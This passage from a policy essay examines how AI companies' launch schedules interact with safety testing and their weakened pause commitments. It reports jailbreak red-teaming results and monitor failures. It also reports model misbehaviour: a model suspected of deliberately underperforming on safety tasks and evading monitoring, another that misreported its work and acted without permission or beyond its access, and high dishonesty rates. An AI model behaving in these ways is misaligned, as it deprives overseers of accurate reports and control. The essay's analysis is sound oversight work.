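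OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives some idea of what a shorter test would miss. Outside attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones, or one for every 229 hours. At that rate, a test a tenth as long would have had a 55 per cent chance of finding none, and OpenAI could then have truthfully reported that its testers had found no universal jailbreak. Hours are only a rough measure, though, because OpenAI noticed that skilled groups succeeded faster and that some less skilled ones never did.

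A company can save time by testing a model before training ends. This is often sensible, as when Apollo's tests of an early Claude Opus 4 gave Anthropic time to correct a training mistake. But customers receive a later version, which may behave differently, and repeating the tests on that version uses up the time saved. A company can also launch first and publish its safety report afterwards. Even if it did every test properly, outsiders cannot object until people are already using the model.

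A launch date can also affect judgement. Many test results are ambiguous, and a company about to launch has a motive to demand proof of danger when it should be asking for proof of safety. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's safety framework, which originally would have required a slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. He said the original rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

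### Early reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week. According to unnamed employees, the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It published the system card almost three months after the launch.

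In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers who once had months to test a new OpenAI model now sometimes had days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. People also told the newspaper that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that the versions were essentially the same and that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but it does less to help testers find an ability nobody has thought to look for.

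Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card. It said on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google published a short one in mid-April. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late. In July xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, although Fortune (2025) notes that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. It had published a card by late August.

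### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on 5 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch as part of its effort to regain the lead in AI coding.

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a large scale, for instance by automatically finding and exploiting important security flaws. OpenAI judges this partly from three tests, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all of them. In one, it completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. But the security company Irregular, which tested it separately, found that it solved none of the challenges in a set of long,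 multi-stage attacks. OpenAI was not certain that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse.

The most important safeguard was a monitor that OpenAI calls the Safety Reasoner, a second model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Red-teamers attacked it for 3,526 hours in total, but they did so in December and January, when it was protecting older models. OpenAI thought a newer model would probably not change the results much. Besides the six complete jailbreaks, the red-teamers found 14 partial ones, each of which worked on at least four of six test requests. They also found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks were no reason to stop the launch and said it would fix them.

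The UK AI Security Institute, which had early access, took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that fitted in one message. With 200 tries at each forbidden request, the jailbreak worked at least once on about 78 per cent of them. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be less than 1 per cent. OpenAI answered that it would still monitor suspicious accounts after a jailbreak, and an account that sends the same attack hundreds of times should be fairly easy to spot. The decision to launch with known jailbreaks was therefore defensible, though it depended on a monitoring system that had recently missed 132 cases.

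The public argument was about different safeguards, which Fortune (2026) describes as protections for large-scale internal deployment. They are meant to catch a model that acts deceptively, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI's framework required them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

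In a note near the end of the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. In the section on hacking, it wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers reported that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours. OpenAI's confidence that the condition did not apply seems hard to justify, though it did not quite contradict itself, because a model can improve at long-horizon autonomy without becoming dangerous.

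Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that even if the rule had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. Compliance had become a legal question because a California law in force since January requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Gallagher puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

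The most telling part of the case is that OpenAI treated two similar doubts differently. When it could not rule out that the model was highly capable at hacking, it applied the safeguards for that risk, which were ready after what OpenAI called months of work. It also could not reliably measure the model's autonomy, but it did not apply the safeguards for that risk, which were not ready. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use checked activity only afterwards and would not be adequate for a formal argument that internal use was safe. If it had accepted the critics' reading, it would probably have had to delay the launch. That does not prove that the launch date influenced OpenAI's own reading, and nothing it has published shows that it did.

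The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Experts told Fortune they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards even by then.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computation before answering. Google released an updated version on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and more than doubling a score would seem to qualify. But Google published no safety results with the update.

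When the Midas Project asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by the existing evaluations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). After a second enquiry, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released a new model. Its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, called the model "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to Deep Think's results. Subscribers had apparently been using an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous model.

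Before this came out, Noam Brown of OpenAI had partly defended Google. He argued that a model's ability now depends on how much computation people spend on each answer, and that anyone willing to pay could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He concluded that developers should test what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computation per question, and that they would then not need to test each new mode separately. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz agreed that developers should test models with this kind of assistance, but replied that working out how to spend the money well is much of the difficulty, so a company that does it for its customers gives them more power. Brown's point is a good one about safety tests in general, but it does not cover this release, because Google had also changed the model.

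The results were reassuring when they arrived. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode:

- The model gave accurate information about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but not the complete instructions that would significantly help an attacker.
- It was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but stayed below the critical level. Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google allowed for the cost of the extra computation.
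- On a set of AI research tasks it scored 1.27, where 1 is the human benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04.
- It solved three tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, almost every time. No earlier model had managed this consistently, but its results on the other tests were uneven.

Google may well have finished this testing before 12 February, but outsiders can't tell because the card gives only the month. Mowshowitz reports that Google did not think its framework strictly required new evaluations for the update, so the extra testing counts in its favour. On this evidence, the failures were in the reporting and in a first answer that was wrong about which model people were using.

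Google had been more careful with earlier versions of Deep Think. On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* specifically for that mode. In its Gemini 3 announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said that safety testers would get Deep Think before subscribers.

### Grok Code Fast 1

In August 2025 xAI published a safety framework with an unusually clear limit. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below 50 per cent. MASK establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts this under pressure. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a rate of 71.9 per cent.

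xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the figure and offers a possible cause: safety training had taught the model to answer every question that did not show clear criminal intent. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the same document says that people could use the model for general chat, and gives this as xAI's reason for running most of the usual safety tests.

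Gallagher argues that dishonesty may matter more in a programming agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on its own and its user relies on its account of what it did. On the other side, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a model causing a catastrophe. If so, exceeding the limit may have done little harm. But xAI chose the test and the number, and it could have exempted programming models when it wrote the rule. Because it instead waived the limit within days, for a reason it could have foreseen, the limit did little to constrain it.

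xAI's next models came in just below it. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when it reasoned before answering, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and 63 per cent when it did not. Gallagher reports 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could easily move a score by one or two points, so a result of 49 per cent does not show much. These scores may reflect real improvement, or xAI may have trained its models until they passed and then stopped.

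There is no direct evidence that a deadline caused any of this. xAI tested for dangerous knowledge on a slightly earlier version of Grok Code Fast 1, but it ran the honesty test on the final version. It seems more likely that the company knew that result and launched anyway than that it ran out of time.

### Releases since June 2026

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 in June 2026. The American government asked it to limit the release, and on 26 June the company said that customers would first need government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). An unnamed source told Axios that officials had stepped in because the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. CAISI ran more tests, and Axios reported on 7 July that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch. OpenAI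 released the model to the public on 9 July.

In this case outside pressure delayed the launch, even though the government's testing programme was supposed to be voluntary. But the delay lasted only about two weeks, and the safeguards were still fairly weak when it ended. In a later comparison, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had refused only 59 per cent of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks. OpenAI had other defences around the model, so not all of the remaining 41 per cent would have succeeded in practice.

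The same comparison gives 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The share of attacks that got past the model's own refusals had fallen from 41 to 8.5 per cent in two months. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests, after concluding that Astra might be the first model to reach "critical", the level above High in its framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received the model first and that paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

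Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models that week, so OpenAI had a strong commercial reason not to wait. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was still harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, called the decline serious, and said more research was needed. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, quotes a monitoring researcher at OpenAI who was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it did not like, though it also notes that OpenAI's system card contained extensive evidence of better alignment. OpenAI argued that a well-aligned model needs less monitoring. That is true, but weaker monitoring also makes a company less likely to discover that it was wrong about the alignment.

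xAI dated its card for Grok 4.6 12 August. Five days later it corrected several results, including those on dishonesty and self-harm, as the list of changes in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) records. Prompt corrections are welcome, but anyone who relied on the first version was using wrong figures for the same test that xAI uses to decide whether it can deploy a model.

### Models that companies held back

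Companies do sometimes delay launches without a request from the government. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, OpenAI delayed its open-weight model for the second time that summer. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the company needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take. Caution made particular sense because OpenAI could not recall the model once it had released the weights. It released the model in early August.

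In the spring of 2026, Anthropic went further with Mythos, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. This meant giving up sales to the general public, at least for a while. But a company loses less from a restricted release than from a full delay, because it can still charge its chosen customers and show everyone else that it has a very strong model.

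The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September, it announced that it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal*) reported that researchers had raised concerns during internal tests. The model was better than its predecessor at completing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed these faults and told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

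After the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. Seventeen months later it blocked GPT-6.1 Astra because of such problems, even though the model was more capable than the one OpenAI was selling. This is evidence that the company had learned something. The decision was also easier in one respect, because Astra's faults appeared in test scores, whereas in 2025 the expert testers had only a feeling that something was wrong.

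The circumstances also made it easier for OpenAI to wait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) points out that the company had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and that its president was due at a White House event on AI the following day. Cancelling a launch that week was probably good for the company's reputation. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, so OpenAI could skip a version and put the work into the next one. By comparison, the *Torrey Canyon* would have waited five days for a tide, at a known cost. Frequent releases create constant deadlines, but a developer that releases a model every month or two may lose little by missing one, unless a rival is about to take its customers.

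### What outsiders can know about these decisions

Most of the evidence about individual launches comes either from the companies themselves or from people who would not give their names.

| Release | What the company published or confirmed | What unnamed people added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | System card almost three months late | OpenAI planned the launch party before it had the test results |
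| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Red-teaming with older models; known jailbreaks at launch; no robust test of autonomy | Nothing important |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Safety results a week after release | Nothing important |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Dishonesty rate of 71.9% against a limit of 50% | Nothing important |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Government clearance for the first customers | Why the government intervened |
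| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Launch cancelled; two faults named | Nothing important |

The middle column is good evidence of what a company had not tested, fixed or published when it launched, but almost none of why. Only the unnamed employees and testers of 2024 and 2025 directly blamed the schedule. They were in a position to know, and OpenAI partly confirmed the 2024 account, but people who contact reporters are more likely to be unhappy than their colleagues. It is well established that companies launch with safety work unfinished, but the claim that deadlines are the main cause rests on weaker evidence and the obvious incentives.

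The sample is also skewed against companies that publish more. Suppose two companies each release ten models and each break their own rules three times. One publishes a full safety report for every model and the other for only two, chosen regardless of what the tests found. Critics who read every report will find three violations at the first company and, on average, 0.6 at the second, so the more open company will look five times worse. Calvin made this complaint about Deep Think, objecting that companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that do nothing "get a free pass". The Midas Project could accuse xAI of breaking its limit only because xAI had published both the limit and the score.

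Good decisions also go unreported. If managers delay an unannounced launch by two weeks because a test went badly, journalists will hear of it only if somebody tells them. Most of the holds the public hears about are ones a company chose to announce. Holding back a model is not necessarily a sign of restraint either. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased "Model 2", which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought was probably the best in the world. A company might hold back such a model because it is dangerous, too expensive to run, or unfinished. Mowshowitz found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring, provided that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

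Companies could settle much of this by publishing when they set each model's launch date, when they finished each safety test, and when they last changed the model. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5.3-Codex, giving the months of its red-teaming and the versions it used. Neither Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro nor xAI's for Grok Code Fast 1 gives the date of a single test.

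## Safety commitments that were weakened

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules, but a company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to stop work on models they could not make safe, though they had also widened the range of risks they test for.

### How a framework works

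The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level at which a dangerous ability requires particular safeguards, and then tests its models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold without those safeguards in place, the developer must withdraw it or stop training stronger ones. This requirement is the pause commitment. The framework is much weaker without it, because a developer that can carry on anyway loses little by not having the safeguards ready.

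Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the steps for weapons of mass destruction were:

1. The threshold was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, who wanted to make and use such weapons. Anthropic would compare what they could do with the model and what they could have done with online resources in 2023.
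2. Full tests came due when a model performed as if it had four times the effective computing power of the last model fully tested, or after six months of smaller improvements. Testers used versions without safety training, since an attacker might get round it. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.
3. The safeguards were AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included defences against persistent misuse and enough security to stop most thieves, though not a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff.
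4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures of equal strength, such as blocking some answers. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model, or delete it if thieves might get it. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was in place.

The policy was demanding because the burden of proof in the second step meant that doubt counted against the model. But Anthropic qualified the pause in a footnote, writing that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

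Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had made a similar promise to governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

### The old and new texts

| Company and subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: missing safeguards | May 2025: use equally strong temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | February 2026: delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
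| Anthropic: security for models that greatly speed up AI research | At least enough to stop theft by states | A recommendation for the whole industry, with research on better security as the company's own plan |
| Anthropic: rivals' conduct | Might lower safeguards if a rival went ahead without them | May cite rivals' risks to justify going ahead; the board and an outside trust must approve if this is a major reason |
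| OpenAI: missing safeguards | December 2023: no release above "medium" risk and no further development above "high", counting safeguards | April 2025: safeguards before release at High; development halts at Critical if they are missing |
| OpenAI: rivals' conduct | No equivalent clause | May adjust its safeguards in response to rivals' releases, under three conditions |
| Google DeepMind: missing safeguards | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or add other measures to keep the model below the threshold | April 2026: release to the public only after an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable |
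| Meta: missing safeguards | 2025: stop development at "critical" risk, and do not release at "high" | April 2026: a senior executive may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model |

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but did not lower any safeguards already in place. The change therefore weakens commitments for future models, which need protections that Anthropic has not yet built.

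Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could roughly double the speed of AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

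The gap is the situation in between, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay then, although a race would be most dangerous in that situation. One careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, even if all the others behave well. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic could still consider a pause and decide against it without breaking any rule.

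OpenAI's clause on rivals has more limits. OpenAI may change its safeguards only if doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, if it discloses the change publicly, and if its protections remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions would prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but they could still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. On an invented scale of 100, if OpenAI normally required safeguards worth 90 and a rival released a similar model with 40, the last condition would permit 41. Only the first condition could then prevent the reduction, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased. Its leaders can also overrule the Safety Advisory Group, although a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI revised its rules again after its pauses in 2026.

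The Future of Life Institute judges that Google DeepMind has "effectively voided" its earlier pause commitment and that Meta has also retreated. This may slightly overstate the change at Google, since the first version already allowed other measures instead of a pause. The institute also complains that nobody outside Google can tell which internal body could stop a release against the wishes of Google's executives. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer must approve each deployment but also runs the AI business that makes the products.

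Anthropic had made smaller changes earlier. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle its models. The change took effect eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under the standard. Anthropic reasoned that a would-be bioterrorist was more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen copy of the model. That may be right, but relaxing the standard so soon before first having to meet it still looks bad.

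### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It published this framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on such frameworks, shortly before the law took effect in January 2026.

Gallagher of the Midas Project objects that this made the weaker document the binding one. She describes the new framework as much thinner than the policy and says it sets risk levels without binding Anthropic to particular safeguards. The detailed promises, which then still included the pause, stayed in a voluntary document, and Anthropic dropped them within two months. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

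Anthropic says it has two documents because it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to concentrate on the worst catastrophes, while laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways and impose other duties. The Future of Life Institute's comparison partly supports this, because the compliance framework covers hacking and the manipulation of people as well as weapons and loss of control, with two levels of danger for each. The framework therefore obliges Anthropic to do less than the policy does, but it doesn't cover fewer subjects. Anthropic's reason doesn't explain why the pause could not have gone into both documents. Most likely, Anthropic did not want a legal duty to pause, which is consistent with its dropping the voluntary one soon afterwards.

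Putting the pause in the legal document might not have saved it, since Gallagher says that current laws do not stop companies from weakening their frameworks. She would prefer that someone other than the companies write the rules. American companies, for example, follow accounting standards written by an independent board that a federal regulator supervises. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom she quotes as an opponent, thinks the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards into law. The two views are compatible if the independent board consists of engineers, but nobody has yet created such a board.

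### Why the companies changed their promises

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Each company could be safer if all of them held back, but a company that holds back alone gains little. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses the strong models it needs for safety research and some of its influence over regulation. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

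Some invented numbers show when this is right. If two careless companies each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, and a careful one has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 10.7%

If the careful company pauses, the total risk only falls to 9.8 per cent. If its customers then move to the other two companies, and the extra money and competition raise the risk from each to 5.5 per cent, the total returns to 10.7 per cent.

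But if the company with the 5 per cent risk pauses, and its two rivals have 1 per cent each, the total risk falls from 6.9 to 2 per cent. The argument against pausing is strong for a careful company in the middle of the field and weak for one with an unusually dangerous model. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead. However, every company is likely to think of itself as the careful one.

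Airlines have less of this problem, because when the FAA grounds a type of aircraft, no airline can gain by continuing to fly it. AI companies have started to ask for something similar. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that this depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The companies have not specified what would start or end such a pause or who would decide, and none has promised to pause first.

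Holden Karnofsky complains that the old rules put pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. That complaint would apply even without competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He had advocated for the change for about a year and takes "significant responsibility" for it. He also concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic had committed to pause regardless of what others did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

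Anthropic's own record gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace a junior remote researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling out this level of ability was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old rule, Anthropic had to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise, so the result depended heavily on those judgements. Anthropic sensibly responded to the doubt by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security. But the next threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI research, required protection against theft by states, which is far harder to provide. Anthropic removed that requirement before it had to decide whether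 a model had reached the next threshold.

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies of this kind once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher treats the new policy as confirmation. The prediction was right about what would happen, but we can't infer from that whether the companies' reasons are bad, because a company that sincerely believed pausing alone would make the world more dangerous would have done the same thing.

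### Whether an honest but weaker promise prevents more errors

Karnofsky's argument resembles the case for giving pilots immunity when they report mistakes. A company might likewise admit more about its models if doing so did not automatically stop a launch.

The comparison has a weakness. A candid report prevents an accident only if somebody acts on it. When a pilot files a report, the FAA decides what happens next, and every crew has to follow its decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve both the risk report and the decision to go ahead.

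How often companies would need to act voluntarily for the new rule to be an improvement depends on how dishonest the old system was. Suppose a company under the old rule recognised only half of its dangerous models but always protected those properly. Half would then be safe. If it recognises 90 per cent under the new rule, it has to protect at least 56 per cent of those to do as well (0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5). If it had recognised 80 per cent under the old rule, it would have to protect 89 per cent. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's decisions under the old policy were reasonable, there was less dishonesty for the new policy to remove, and Anthropic would have to act voluntarily in a very high share of cases for the new policy to be an improvement.

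The definitions also seem to have stayed under pressure after the change. Version 3.0 has a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. In April Anthropic explained that this meant progress in AI as a whole, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant, as would happen if progress from other sources fell to half its old rate and AI tools doubled it back to that rate.

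Anthropic defends this by arguing that a constant rate suggests the trend will continue and not accelerate out of control. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Crossing it can still make outside review compulsory and bring the promises about delay into force. Any such consequence gives a company a reason to define the threshold generously. Removing every consequence would solve that problem but leave little point in having a threshold.

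The old policy also pushed Anthropic to prepare safeguards early, which the company regards as one of the policy's successes. Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, well before it needed them, and had them ready when it launched Claude Opus 4. To replace that pressure, it now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. It had met two of these goals by April 2026, but they only required it to launch some ambitious security research projects and finish an internal report on how long it keeps data. Missing a goal is somewhat embarrassing for Anthropic, whereas the old policy could have kept it from releasing a product if a safeguard wasn't ready.

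The weaker promise probably makes Anthropic more likely to describe a danger accurately and less likely to have a safeguard ready in time. If the danger is catastrophic, a late safeguard is harder to remedy than an inaccurate description. The change might still reduce total risk if rivals would have rushed ahead during a pause, but nobody has been able to test that.

### What the companies strengthened

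The newer frameworks do not restore the pause, but they cover more, which matters because a company cannot respond to a danger it never tests for. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) and some internal deployment. It also added a lower tier for harms that are significant but not severe, and early-warning levels slightly below its main thresholds. Meta added loss of control and published numerical test scores that help determine the risk of hacking. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

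Anthropic's Risk Reports may be the most useful addition. Every three to six months, the company must publish an assessment of all its public models and explain why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. The reports must also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already assessed, and any model that does large-scale research inside the company without human help. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a risky model internally, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This partly makes up for internal models having no outside users to complain about them.

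Anthropic also promises reviews by outsiders who have no financial interest in it and do not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The reviewers would receive a nearly complete report and could publish their disagreements. These are much better terms than evaluators usually get. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, has been able to demand a review, and reviewers have needed its approval.

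Otherwise, a review is required only when a model passes the threshold for speeding up AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. Reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving the report, so their findings may arrive after the company has made its decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers a report, but does not promise this. In July it stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, citing the company's growth and the need to keep some information secret. At least 200 employees must still receive it, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

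### Compliance with the White House commitments

Before most of these frameworks existed, AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more companies that September, and Apple in 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who find faults.

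In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

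The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 83 per cent, Google 80 per cent, and Apple 13 per cent. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who report faults was 34 per cent, which is surprisingly low because such a scheme works only if the company advertises it.

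These figures do not mean that companies broke half of their promises, because a company got no credit for anything it did in private, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they protect a model from theft. Some scores are also too generous. Most companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, in many cases because they did not make models that produce either. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, compared with about half if they had guessed, so another team might have produced noticeably different scores. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. It is hard to tell, for instance, whether a company has kept a promise to "empower" a safety team.

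The study shows most clearly that nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept their public promises. The White House obtained those promises without requiring the companies to report on them, and even well-funded researchers can score only what companies choose to publish. The study does not cover xAI and the Chinese developers because they never signed.

### The AI Safety Index

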